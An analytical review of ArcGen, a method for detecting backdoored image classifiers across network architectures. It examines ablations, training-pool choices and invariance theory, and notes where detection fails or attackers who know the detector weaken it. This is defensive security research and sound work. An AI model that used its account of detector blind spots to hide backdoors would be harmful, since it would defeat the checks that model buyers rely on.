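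ArcGen's best and worst scores both come from the Blended attack on GTSRB, where it scores 0.97 on MobileNetV2 and 0.57 on EfficientNetB0. If the 0.57 is based on 256 models of each kind, its margin of error is about ±0.05, so the detector is probably better than chance, but not by enough to be useful. Yang and colleagues call the GTSRB scores on EfficientNetB0 an isolated case and describe the scores on other datasets as comparable to those on seen architectures. The second claim is too generous for CIFAR-10, where ArcGen scores 0.75 on EfficientNetB0 against BadNets and at least 0.92 on each seen architecture.

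Some of the improvement has little to do with unseen architectures. On CIFAR-10, ArcGen also beats MNTD on the seen architectures, by 0.24 against BadNets and 0.23 against Blended. Against BadNets, the drop from seen to unseen architectures is similar for both detectors, at 0.10 for ArcGen and 0.13 for MNTD. But MNTD starts at 0.69, so it can't fall much further before it reaches chance, which is 0.5. Measured as a lead over chance, ArcGen keeps about 76% of its lead on unseen architectures and MNTD only 31%. ArcGen therefore seems to transfer better on CIFAR-10, as well as being a better detector there in general.

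The comparison with MM-BD, the detector that needs no training pool, is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues report average AUC leads of 0.13 to 0.18 on the four datasets. But MM-BD's AUCs seem to come from yes-or-no verdicts at one cut-off, which usually gives a lower AUC than ranking the scores, so part of the lead may be an artefact.

The ArcGen paper also doesn't report how much results differed across the five runs. Its training settings list a single random seed, 0, and don't explain what changed between runs. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between versions of ArcGen therefore mean little. Leads of 0.2 or more are too large for variation between runs to matter.

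### Transformers, new classes and new attacks

Three further tests make the target models less like the shadow models. The table shows mean AUCs on unseen architectures, which in the first two rows are only the three vision transformers.

| Test | ArcGen | MNTD |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers on ImageNet, BadNets | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Transformers on ImageNet, Blended | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Different ImageNet classes, BadNets | 0.78 | 0.66 |
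| Different ImageNet classes, Blended | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SIG on MNIST | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| WaNet on GTSRB | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack on GTSRB | 0.81 | 0.73 |

ArcGen scores well on transformers even though every shadow model in that test is convolutional. But MNTD scores nearly as well without any alignment, so these results are weak evidence for the alignment losses. On ViT-B/16, ArcGen leads MNTD by 0.02 on BadNets attacks and 0.03 on Blended attacks. With 64 models of each kind, the margin of error on either detector's score is around ±0.07.

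In the test with different ImageNet classes, ArcGen's mean AUC on seen architectures hardly changes. On unseen ones, it falls from 0.86 to 0.78 for BadNets and from 0.88 to 0.76 for Blended. MNTD shows the same pattern, so ArcGen reduces the problem of combining a new architecture with new classes but doesn't remove it. Transformers lose the most, with ArcGen's AUC on ViT-L/32 dropping from 0.95 to 0.68 against Blended.

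SIG, WaNet and BppAttack are absent from training. SIG adds sinusoidal stripes to the whole image, so it is fairly similar to the shadow models' full-image triggers. WaNet and BppAttack are a stronger test because they don't add a pattern to the image. ArcGen has the highest score on all nine combinations of attack and unseen architecture. On seen architectures, MNTD is sometimes slightly better. Against WaNet, it scores 1.00 on both SENet18 and ResNet18, while ArcGen scores 0.97 and 0.99.

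### Taking ArcGen apart

Yang and colleagues ran an ablation on GTSRB, removing one component of their method at a time to see how much the results changed. The table gives the AUCs against BadNets, with MNTD for comparison.

| Version | Mean of seen | MobileNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ArcGen | 0.977 | 0.944 | 0.840 | 0.618 |
| Without sample-level loss | 0.978 | 0.935 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
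| Without distribution-level loss | 0.974 | 0.892 | 0.771 | 0.625 |
| Without both losses | 0.897 | 0.591 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| Without weight masking | 0.974 | 0.919 | 0.790 | 0.619 |
| Without alignment layers | 0.518 | 0.592 | 0.559 | 0.524 |
| MNTD | 0.907 | 0.568 | 0.517 | 0.517 |

#### Either loss is nearly enough

On MobileNetV2, removing the sample-level loss lowers detection performance by 0.009, and removing the distribution-level loss lowers it by 0.052. Removing both lowers it by 0.353, to about MNTD's level. The two losses have mostly the same effect, so each looks unimportant when it alone is removed.

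Yang and colleagues credit the sample-level loss with about 1.2% of overall performance and the distribution-level loss with 4.5%. Both figures measure what a loss adds when the other is already there. A fairer way to divide the credit is to average what each loss adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

$$C_{\text{dist}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.935-0.591)+(0.944-0.892)\big] = 0.198$$

$$C_{\text{sample}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.892-0.591)+(0.944-0.935)\big] = 0.155$$

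On this measure, the distribution-level loss accounts for 56% of the gain on MobileNetV2 and the sample-level loss for 44%. The distribution-level loss is the better choice for a defender who wants only one, because it recovers about 98% of the average gain on unseen architectures and doesn't require backdoored models with matching triggers. The Blended results are similar, at 97% with only the distribution-level loss and 90% with only the sample-level loss.

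The ablation doesn't show that the losses work by removing architecture information, because they also raise scores on seen architectures. The detector's scores rise from 0.87 on SENet18 and 0.85 on ResNet18 with neither loss to at least 0.96 on both with one or both losses. Yang and colleagues attribute this to reduced architectural bias, which is plausible because the detector no longer has to handle each architecture's outputs separately. But any extra objective can also act as a regulariser that stops the alignment layers from memorising the shadow models.

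The sample-level loss could improve detection for an even simpler reason. It pulls backdoored models together but never benign ones, which could help the detector separate the two classes whether or not the loss reduces the architecture confound.

Two controls would help separate these explanations. The first would train the discriminator on randomly shuffled architecture labels, which would keep the adversarial training but give it no real architecture signal to remove. The second would apply the sample-level loss to groups of backdoored models that share an architecture but have different triggers. If ArcGen kept most of its gain with these changes, invariance would not be the main reason it works.

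#### The layers and the losses need each other

The alignment layers add almost nothing without the losses. A version of ArcGen that keeps the layers and weight masking but drops the losses averages 0.53 on unseen architectures against BadNets, the same as MNTD. Against Blended on ShuffleNetV2, it scores 0.50, which is worse than MNTD's 0.77. The extra parameters therefore don't explain ArcGen's advantage on GTSRB.

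Removing the layers but keeping the losses hurts detection much more. Yang and colleagues moved the same two layers into the detector, so the network stayed the same size but both losses acted on the raw outputs. The table shows mean AUCs against BadNets for the four combinations of losses and layers, where MNTD approximates the version with neither.

| | Seen, without losses | Seen, with losses | Unseen, without losses | Unseen, with losses |
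|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without alignment layers | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| With alignment layers | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With the losses but without the layers, detection is near chance even on architectures in the training pool. During training, the detection loss never fell far and the discriminator's loss did not settle easily. This fits the previous section's account, since queries that hide the architecture seem to hide the backdoor too.

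The result doesn't prove that the losses always need separate layers. Yang and colleagues give the distribution-level loss a weight of 1, and a smaller weight might have hidden less of the backdoor from a detector without alignment layers. They varied this weight, and how often they applied the sample-level loss, only for the full method, whose performance held up across the values they tried.

#### Weight masking helps a little

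Removing the random weight masks lowers the mean AUC on unseen architectures by 0.02 against BadNets and 0.01 against Blended. Most of the drop comes from ShuffleNetV2, where AUC falls by about 0.05 for each attack. These small differences match the expectation that a network's architecture is still recognisable after masking.

None of the components fixes the poor detection on EfficientNetB0. With the layers and at least one alignment loss in place, AUC stays between 0.57 and 0.63 for both attacks. Removing the sample-level loss raises AUC by about 0.02, which could be noise.

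The ablation also doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 results. MNTD does badly there even on seen architectures, and Yang and colleagues don't test whether the layers alone would help on that dataset. The improvement might come from the losses, the larger network or longer training.

### Which architectures to train on

The eight GTSRB training pools used earlier to test MNTD also allow a fairer test of ArcGen. For each architecture, the table compares the mean AUC over pools that include it with the mean over pools that don't.

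| Architecture | MNTD, in the pool | MNTD, not in the pool | ArcGen, in the pool | ArcGen, not in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| SENet18 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| ResNet18 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

Leaving an architecture out of training lowers MNTD's score by 0.27 on average and ArcGen's by 0.10. This is the best evidence that ArcGen reduces the architecture problem, because it compares results on the same architecture with and without that architecture in training. Except on the Simple CNN, ArcGen does about as well on architectures left out of training as MNTD does on architectures included in it. The evidence covers one dataset and one attack.

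The choice of pool still matters a great deal. The next table gives ArcGen's AUC on the two architectures that no pool contained.

| Architectures in the pool | ShuffleNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN, SENet18 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Simple CNN, MobileNetV2 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Simple CNN, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Simple CNN, MobileNetV2, ResNet18 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
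| Simple CNN, SENet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| MobileNetV2, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Simple CNN, SENet18, ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

Changing the pool shifts ArcGen's score by up to 0.30 on ShuffleNetV2 and 0.41 on EfficientNetB0. Replacing MNTD with ArcGen while keeping the pool fixed raises the score by an average of 0.20 and 0.16, respectively. On EfficientNetB0, MNTD with its best pool scores 0.68, higher than the 0.62 ArcGen scores with the pool from the main experiment.

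That main pool (the Simple CNN, SENet18 and ResNet18) is ArcGen's second worst, as it was MNTD's, so ArcGen's GTSRB scores in the main experiment probably understate what it can do with a better pool. The 0.90 on EfficientNetB0 also shows that backdoored EfficientNetB0 networks produce a trace on GTSRB that a detector can learn to recognise from other architectures, which MNTD's results had left unclear.

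In Yang and colleagues' experiments, three-architecture pools do better on average than two-architecture pools, mostly because one pair, the Simple CNN and SENet18, does badly. They conclude that more architectures generally help, but among pools that contain MobileNetV2, the average over ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 falls from 0.88 with two architectures to 0.86 with three and 0.82 with four. MobileNetV2 probably helps because its design is similar to those of ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. A defender should therefore look for designs that resemble the likely targets before adding more architectures.

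Similarity doesn't explain all the results, however. Adding ResNet18 to the pool of Simple CNN and MobileNetV2 raises MNTD's AUC on SENet18, a closely related network, from 0.65 to 0.72, but lowers ArcGen's from 0.97 to 0.87. One possible reason is that the discriminator has to distinguish ResNet18 from the other two, so training discards features typical of residual networks, including some that would reveal a backdoor in SENet18. Yang and colleagues note that adding architectures can lower performance and leave the cause to future work.

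ArcGen is clearly worse than MNTD in one of the pool results. With a pool of only the Simple CNN and MobileNetV2, ArcGen scores 0.92 on the Simple CNN, while MNTD scores 0.98.

### Do scores line up across architectures?

Separate AUCs can't show whether one cut-off would work for all architectures, but the results tables also have an "All" column, which Yang and colleagues don't define. It can't be an average of the separate AUCs, because in a test against an attacker who knows the detector, MNTD's "All" value is 0.39 while its separate AUCs run from 0.49 to 0.63.

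As suggested earlier, it is more likely a single AUC for the models of all architectures together. With $K$ architectures and equal numbers of models, that would be

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{a}\sum_{a'} \Pr\big(s(f_{\text{bd}}^{a}) > s(f_{\text{ben}}^{a'})\big)$$

where $f_{\text{bd}}^{a}$ is a backdoored model of architecture $a$ and $f_{\text{ben}}^{a'}$ a benign model of architecture $a'$. With six architectures, only one pair in six compares models of the same design. The table sets this value beside the mean of the separate AUCs.

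| Dataset | Attack | ArcGen, mean | ArcGen, "All" | MNTD, mean | MNTD, "All" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | BadNets | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GTSRB | Blended | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| MNIST | BadNets | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| MNIST | Blended | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| ImageNet | BadNets | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
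| ImageNet | Blended | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The clearest gap is on CIFAR-10 against BadNets, where the six separate AUCs average 0.877 and the pooled AUC is 0.799. The 36 terms in the sum total $36 \times 0.7985 = 28.75$. The six separate AUCs account for 5.26, which leaves 23.48 for the 30 terms that pair different architectures, an average of 0.78. So a backdoored model outranks a benign model of its own architecture 88% of the time and a benign model of another architecture 78% of the time. ArcGen's scores still shift with architecture, although its training was meant to remove that influence.

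On ImageNet against Blended, pooling lowers detection performance by 0.08 for ArcGen and 0.07 for MNTD. ArcGen is the better detector in that test, but its scores are no more consistent between architectures than MNTD's. On CIFAR-10 against BadNets, pooling lowers MNTD's performance by only 0.02, but MNTD is already near chance there, so it has less room to fall.

A pooled AUC close to the mean of the separate AUCs doesn't prove that scores are comparable across architectures. Suppose a detector gives benign models of architecture A a score of 0 and backdoored ones a score of 1, but gives every model of architecture B a score of 0.5. The separate AUCs are 1 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.75. The pooled AUC is 0.875, because the backdoored models in A outrank the benign ones in B, and the backdoored models in B outrank the benign ones in A. A detector's failure on one architecture can therefore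 push the pooled AUC above the mean and hide a shift in scores elsewhere. This may be happening on GTSRB, where ArcGen barely separates backdoored from benign EfficientNetB0 networks.

ArcGen's pooled AUC is still higher than MNTD's in all eight tests, by 0.04 to 0.29. Yang and colleagues don't report ArcGen's detection and false-alarm rates at a cut-off chosen on the seen architectures, and we would also need those to judge whether it would be useful to a buyer.

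### Costs

Training the shadow models for one of the smaller datasets takes 48 hours on eight graphics cards. On GTSRB, training ArcGen's layers and queries adds 3.5 hours, compared with half an hour for MNTD and 5.8 hours for ULPs. The 3.5 hours correspond to 300 epochs, but the paper's list of training settings gives 90, which would take just over an hour. Someone repeating the experiment would have to try both or check the paper's linked code.

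Yang and colleagues argue that ArcGen saves computation in the long run, because a defender using MNTD has to train more shadow models for each new architecture. On GTSRB this mostly holds, since ArcGen's scores on left-out architectures are close to MNTD's scores on included ones. But a defender can reuse an ArcGen detector only for tasks with the same number of classes, because the alignment layers take a vector of fixed length. If the number of classes differs, Yang and colleagues say the defender has to retrain the detector. The defender would also need shadow models for the new task.

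### Independent evidence

The ArcGen paper's running head is *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, 2025. No other group seems to have published a replication, so all of ArcGen's scores come from the team that designed it.

Two later studies are relevant to the problem but don't resolve it. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes a detector that needs no clean images or surrogate data. However, the defender must know the target's architecture and be able to send inputs directly to the network's head, the part that turns internal features into class scores. A buyer with black-box access can't meet either requirement.

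*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) used a benchmark of more than 30,000 models and found that existing data-free detectors, which work without clean samples, fail on most pre-trained models, even though earlier studies reported strong performance. ArcGen needs images to train its shadow models, so this finding doesn't apply to it directly. ArcGen's only results on pre-trained networks are for the three vision transformers, each trained to recognise ten ImageNet classes.

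## When does removing architecture information fail or do harm?

ArcGen's training pool contains equal numbers of backdoored and benign models of each architecture. In a less balanced pool, architecture helps predict which models have backdoors, so a detector can't be accurate if its features don't depend on architecture. Even with a balanced pool, the features may still contain architecture information. A new architecture may also differ from the training architectures in a way the pool didn't cover, or a backdoor may leave a different trace in it.

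### When architecture predicts the label

Suppose that 80% of the models of architecture A have backdoors, but only 20% of the models of architecture B. If the features have the same distribution in both architectures, any detector that uses them flags the same share $p$ of each. In A, the share of models it flags differs from the share with backdoors by $|0.8-p|$, so it must misclassify at least that share. The same reasoning applies to B, and the two error rates therefore satisfy

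$$\mathrm{err}_A + \mathrm{err}_B \;\ge\; |0.8-p| + |0.2-p| \;\ge\; 0.6$$

With $p = 0.5$, for example, the detector misses backdoors in at least 30% of all A models and raises false alarms on at least 30% of all B models.

A detector that flagged every A model and no B models would do better on this population, even though it had learned nothing about backdoors. It would be wrong about 20% of each, so the two error rates would sum to 0.4. This detector would stop working as soon as the proportions changed, but it shows how much the invariance requirement increases error here.

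The two goals conflict because the backdoor label predicts the architecture. If there are equal numbers of A and B models, guessing "A" for every backdoored model and "B" for every benign one is right 80% of the time. Any feature that identifies backdoors perfectly therefore lets a discriminator predict the architecture with at least 80% accuracy, and ArcGen's distribution-level loss penalises such features.

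Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a more general result, which also covers features that are only partly invariant. In terms of two architectures, it states that

$$\mathrm{err}_A + \mathrm{err}_B \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\text{labels}) - d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\text{features})\Big)^2$$

as long as the labels differ between the architectures at least as much as the features do. Here $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in bits. With identical feature distributions and rates of 80% and 20%, the right-hand side is only 0.14, much weaker than the 0.6 from the direct argument. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't always the tightest.

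Zhao and colleagues also saw alignment do harm in practice. They used gradient reversal to train classifiers to transfer between three sets of digit images (MNIST, USPS and SVHN) in which the ten digits occur in different proportions. In four transfer tasks, accuracy on the new dataset rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy on the original dataset kept improving. The experiment doesn't prove that the different proportions caused the decline, but they saw a similar pattern with artificially unbalanced datasets. A defender might not notice such a decline, because it would occur on architectures for which the defender has no labelled models.

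*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) restates the theorem and concludes that methods that learn invariant features and minimise the training error are "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ.

A defender who trains the shadow models can avoid this conflict by backdooring half of each architecture, because $p = 0.5$ then permits zero error in both. The argument therefore doesn't count against ArcGen's published results. It matters to a defender who collects models from public sites, where one architecture might have many known backdoored examples and another almost none.

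That defender can instead align the features within each class, as described earlier. The overall feature distributions of the two architectures could then still differ, so the detector could flag 80% of A and 20% of B without error. Weighting the discriminator's examples by class has a similar purpose.

Neither remedy works if every model with architecture A has a backdoor, because there are no benign A models to align or weight. The defender then has to train some benign A models.

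### What a defeated discriminator can miss

An architecture discriminator that does no better than chance during training may simply be a poor classifier. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this directly. They trained networks on Twitter messages to predict either the sentiment of a message or whether it mentioned another user. Using gradient reversal, they also trained the networks to hide the author's race, gender or age. (Their race labels were predictions from location and word use.)

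The adversary, which has the same role as ArcGen's discriminator, finished with an accuracy within four percentage points of chance (50%) in every case. Elazar and Goldberg then froze each network and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, to recover the attribute from the network's features. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy in per cent.

| Main task | Hidden attribute | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
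|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's accuracy suggested. It cut the fresh classifier's lead over chance by 59% for race in the sentiment task, but by only 16% for gender. The fresh classifier also recovered race with 59.7% accuracy on messages held out from adversarial training, so the leak wasn't limited to the training data.

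Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by making it larger, giving its loss more weight and using up to five adversaries at once. Each change helped in some settings, but none removed all the information. Using five adversaries reduced the recovery of race in the sentiment task to 54.8%. Giving the adversary's loss a weight of 5 reduced sentiment accuracy to chance.

They also tried periodically restarting the adversary from random weights, and letting it train for a while before the features changed again. Both should help if the problem is that the adversary is outdated, as in the earlier example where two architectures keep swapping places, but neither improved on the other methods.

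Unbalanced data made the leak worse. When Elazar and Goldberg correlated race with sentiment in the sentiment data, the fresh classifier recovered race 60.6% of the time after adversarial training, compared with 56.0% for balanced data. They tested the classifier on balanced data, so it couldn't succeed just by predicting sentiment.

Yang and colleagues support their claim that ArcGen removes architecture information with t-SNE plots, in which the architectures overlap more than they do for MNTD, and with curves of the discriminator's loss during training. The plots can hide differences that a classifier would find, and the loss has the weakness that Elazar and Goldberg's experiment exposed. Yang and colleagues don't report a test with a fresh classifier, so the claim that ArcGen's features are invariant is untested, even for the three architectures seen in training.

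The missing test would take little extra work, because Yang and colleagues already have 256 benign and 256 BadNets target models of each seen architecture on the smaller datasets. They could train a new classifier to predict architecture from the aligned features of about 1,200 of these models, then test it on the remaining 300 or so. Chance accuracy would be 33%, with a margin of error of about ±5 points. Testing benign and backdoored models separately would also reveal differences that cancel out when the two classes are mixed.

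Text and backdoor features may not leak to the same extent. Elazar and Goldberg found that the messages whose authors' race was easiest to recover contained rarer words, and suggested that training had not updated the features of these words often enough. ArcGen's features come from a fixed set of queries, so rare words are not a problem for it. However, its discriminator learns from only 1,536 networks, compared with about 160,000 messages for the text adversary, and could easily miss a weak signal.

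Other methods may remove information more reliably than adversarial training. *BLIND* (2022) reports that adversarial training was too unstable to use as a baseline in its experiments, and cites later methods that reduce leakage better. For backdoor detection, one simple option would be to train a linear classifier to predict the architecture, remove the feature directions it uses, and repeat until a new linear classifier does no better than chance. A nonlinear classifier might still recover the architecture.

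A leak also matters less in backdoor detection than in fairness or privacy. Elazar and Goldberg wanted a guarantee that no decision could depend on race, while a model buyer wants correct verdicts. Architecture information in the features does no harm if the detector ignores it. If a newly trained classifier could predict the architecture from the features, that would cast doubt on the explanation for ArcGen's better scores, but not on the scores themselves.

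### When a new architecture differs in a new way

Even perfect alignment of three architectures doesn't guarantee anything about a fourth. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, examined when aligning the training domains should help with an unseen one. They extended an earlier bound, which becomes, for backdoor detection,

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{new}} \le \lambda^{*} + \sum_a \varphi_a\,\mathrm{err}_a + \frac{1}{2}\min_{S\in\mathcal{O}} d(S, P_{\text{new}}) + \frac{1}{2}\max_{a,a'} d(P_a, P_{a'})$$

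Here $P_a$ is the feature distribution of seen architecture $a$, $P_{\text{new}}$ is the feature distribution of the new architecture, and $d$ measures how well classifiers of a given type can distinguish two distributions. The weights $\varphi_a$ sum to 1. The term $\lambda^{*}$ is small if, for each seen architecture, some detector works on both that architecture and the new one.

Ordinary training lowers the second term, the errors on seen architectures. Gradient reversal aims to lower the last term, the largest distance between any two seen architectures. The third term is the distance from the new architecture to a region $\mathcal{O}$ around the seen ones. This region can include every distribution whose distance from each seen architecture is no more than that largest distance.

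The defender can't measure the third term, and alignment can make it larger. As training draws the seen architectures together, the largest distance between them falls and the region shrinks. A new architecture that was inside the region may then be outside it. Sicilia and colleagues don't claim that this always happens, since training also changes the new architecture's features. But the bound explains why a discriminator's loss on seen architectures is a poor guide to performance on others.

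It may also explain why the choice of training architectures affects ArcGen so much. It doesn't predict which pools will work, because nobody has measured the distances.

#### Evidence from image classifiers

Sicilia and colleagues tested gradient reversal on PACS and Office-Home, two image collections that each show the same kinds of object in four styles, such as photographs and drawings. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. They also tried to counter the shrinking region by altering half of the training images to make their style easier to recognise while keeping the predicted object the same. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on the unseen style.

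| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Gradient reversal | Gradient reversal with altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, AlexNet | 71.9 | 74.5 | 75.1 |
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 78.7 | 80.8 | 81.7 |
| Office-Home, ResNet-18 | 65.3 | 65.6 | 65.8 |

Gradient reversal helped on average, but not on every style. With AlexNet, it raised accuracy on sketches from 60.3% to 66.3% but lowered accuracy on photographs from 89.3% to 88.3%.

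A larger comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), found no benefit. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets. They gave every method the same network designs, kinds of random image alteration and number of attempts to find good settings. The table shows average accuracy on unseen domains for ordinary training and four methods that align features, broken down by how the researchers chose the settings.

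| Method | Settings chosen on seen domains | Settings chosen by holding out one seen domain at a time | Settings chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Gradient reversal | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| Gradient reversal within each class | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| Matching means and covariances | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

None of the eight alternatives beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. When the researchers chose settings on seen domains, aligning features within each class was no better than aligning whole domains, although these datasets weren't designed to test the 80% and 20% problem. With settings chosen the same way, all nine methods scored between 51% and 52% on Colored MNIST, the earlier example of correlation shift.

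The two studies report opposite results on PACS. Sicilia and colleagues saw gains of at least two points from gradient reversal, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz saw accuracy fall from 85.7% to 84.6%. The second study used a larger network, ResNet-50, and put more effort into tuning ordinary training. A weak baseline can make alignment look more useful than it is. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't claim to have refuted earlier work, since the alignment methods might also improve with similar effort.

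#### Is ArcGen different?

ArcGen beats MNTD by an average of 0.18 in AUC on unseen architectures, which looks far larger than any of these gains, though AUC and accuracy aren't directly comparable. Part of the lead could come from a weak baseline, because MNTD has no alignment layers and, in a comparison of computing requirements on GTSRB, trained for only 50 epochs while ArcGen trained for 300.

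The best evidence against this objection is the ablation on GTSRB, where ArcGen lost its lead on unseen architectures without the alignment losses. But Yang and colleagues report no such ablation for the other three datasets. Alignment also plausibly helps more here than in photographs, because architecture strongly affects a network's outputs on optimised queries.

A defender also needs a way to choose ArcGen's settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method for unseen domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and warn that researchers can inflate results by choosing settings by their performance on the test domain. Yang and colleagues don't describe how they chose theirs. Their sensitivity tests cover the two alignment settings but not the learning rate or the length of training.

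A defender could hold out each of the three seen architectures in turn and choose the settings with the highest average AUC on the held-out one. This requires no new shadow models, and at 3.5 hours per run on GTSRB, it would take about 11 hours for each combination of settings. However, each trial trains on only two architectures, and the best settings for two may not be the best for three.

### Does a backdoor leave the same trace in every architecture?

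As the earlier example with Simple CNNs and ResNets showed, a feature can have the same distribution in two architectures and opposite meanings. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which alignment itself causes this reversal. Translated to backdoor detection, it has one feature and two architectures, with half of each architecture's models backdoored:

- In the seen architecture, the feature is spread evenly from −1 to 0, and models above −0.5 have backdoors.
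- In the new architecture, it is spread evenly from 1 to 2, and models below 1.5 have backdoors.

Before alignment, flagging every model with a value between −0.5 and 1.5 works perfectly for both architectures. Suppose alignment then adds 1 to the feature in the seen architecture and subtracts 1 in the new one. Both architectures now cover the range from 0 to 1, so a discriminator can't distinguish them. But values above 0.5 now indicate a backdoor in the seen architecture and a benign model in the new one. Any decision a detector makes about a given value is right for one architecture and wrong for the other, so its error rates on the two architectures always add up to 1.

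Balancing the pool doesn't prevent this, because both architectures are already balanced. The detection loss would penalise the reversal on architectures seen in training, but the defender has no labels for a new architecture and wouldn't notice it there.

Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound that separates this problem from the others. If $f_{\text{seen}}$ and $f_{\text{new}}$ give the probability that a model with certain features has a backdoor in each architecture, then

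$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{new}} \le \mathrm{err}_{\text{seen}} + d(P_{\text{seen}}, P_{\text{new}}) + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{seen}}|f_{\text{seen}}-f_{\text{new}}|,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}|f_{\text{seen}}-f_{\text{new}}|\big\}$$

The last term is small only if the same features indicate a backdoor in both architectures. ArcGen's training can't ensure this for an architecture it never uses, so the method has to assume it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that every domain generalisation method likewise assumes some kind of invariance that its users can't test in advance.

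#### A failed attempt to break the assumption

Yang and colleagues tested the assumption by trying to train backdoored networks whose ArcGen features depended strongly on architecture. They used ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 with a BadNets trigger. The networks learned their ordinary task, but the trigger's success rate stayed close to zero. Yang and colleagues take this to suggest that most backdoor features are independent of architecture.

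The failure is weak evidence for that conclusion, because training can miss a solution that exists. The model was trained on several goals at once, and the backdoor may have failed to form because the added goal was too strong or the optimisation went badly. Yang and colleagues also don't report a control with an equally demanding extra goal unrelated to architecture. If the backdoor failed to form there too, we could learn little about shared traces from the original failure.

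The experiment also measured something slightly different from ArcGen's assumption, which is that a backdoor causes a similar change across architectures. The networks' features could depend strongly on architecture even if a backdoor changes them in a similar way in each one. The experiment used ArcGen's own features, which training had already pushed towards invariance, so the result may not apply to raw outputs.

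#### Better evidence for a shared trace

ArcGen's scores on left-out architectures are more convincing. The comparison of training pools showed that ArcGen did well on GTSRB architectures it had not been trained on. If backdoors left unrelated traces in different architectures, training a detector on some architectures would not help it rank backdoored models of another above benign ones. Backdoors in the left-out architectures must therefore have something in common with backdoors in the others, at least for the BadNets attack.

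This evidence covers only the combinations that Yang and colleagues tested. Adapter methods aren't architectures, but Z-PEFT's failure on AdaLoRA adapters shows that a trace can reverse between closely related designs. A new architecture could behave like AdaLoRA, and the defender would find out only by testing labelled models of that architecture.

An attacker might also try to remove the trace on purpose. In tests by Yang and colleagues, ArcGen performed worse against attackers who knew the detector, but still better than MNTD overall.

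### A new number of classes requires a new detector

ArcGen does not have to be trained on every architecture, but it still needs separate training for each number of classes, because its alignment layers accept only a fixed number of output features. MNTD and ULPs have the same limit.

Yang and colleagues are inconsistent about whether ArcGen needs retraining for new tasks. They write in their discussion of costs that it trains only once and generalises to unseen architectures and tasks, but they list as a limitation that it must be retrained when the number of classes changes. The second statement is correct, and their test with different ImageNet classes doesn't contradict it, because both sets had ten classes.

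Most of the compute goes into training shadow models with the new number of classes, and little into retraining the detector. A company that inspects many models for the same ten-class task can reuse the shadow models, while a buyer with one unusual model has to train a full set to check that model alone.

A detector could in principle accept any number of classes by applying the same small network to each class's probabilities across the queries and keeping the highest score, much as MM-BD compares the margins of different classes. Yang and colleagues leave the problem to future research. Even with a class-by-class detector, probabilities would still shrink as they spread over more classes, so the number of classes could become another confound.
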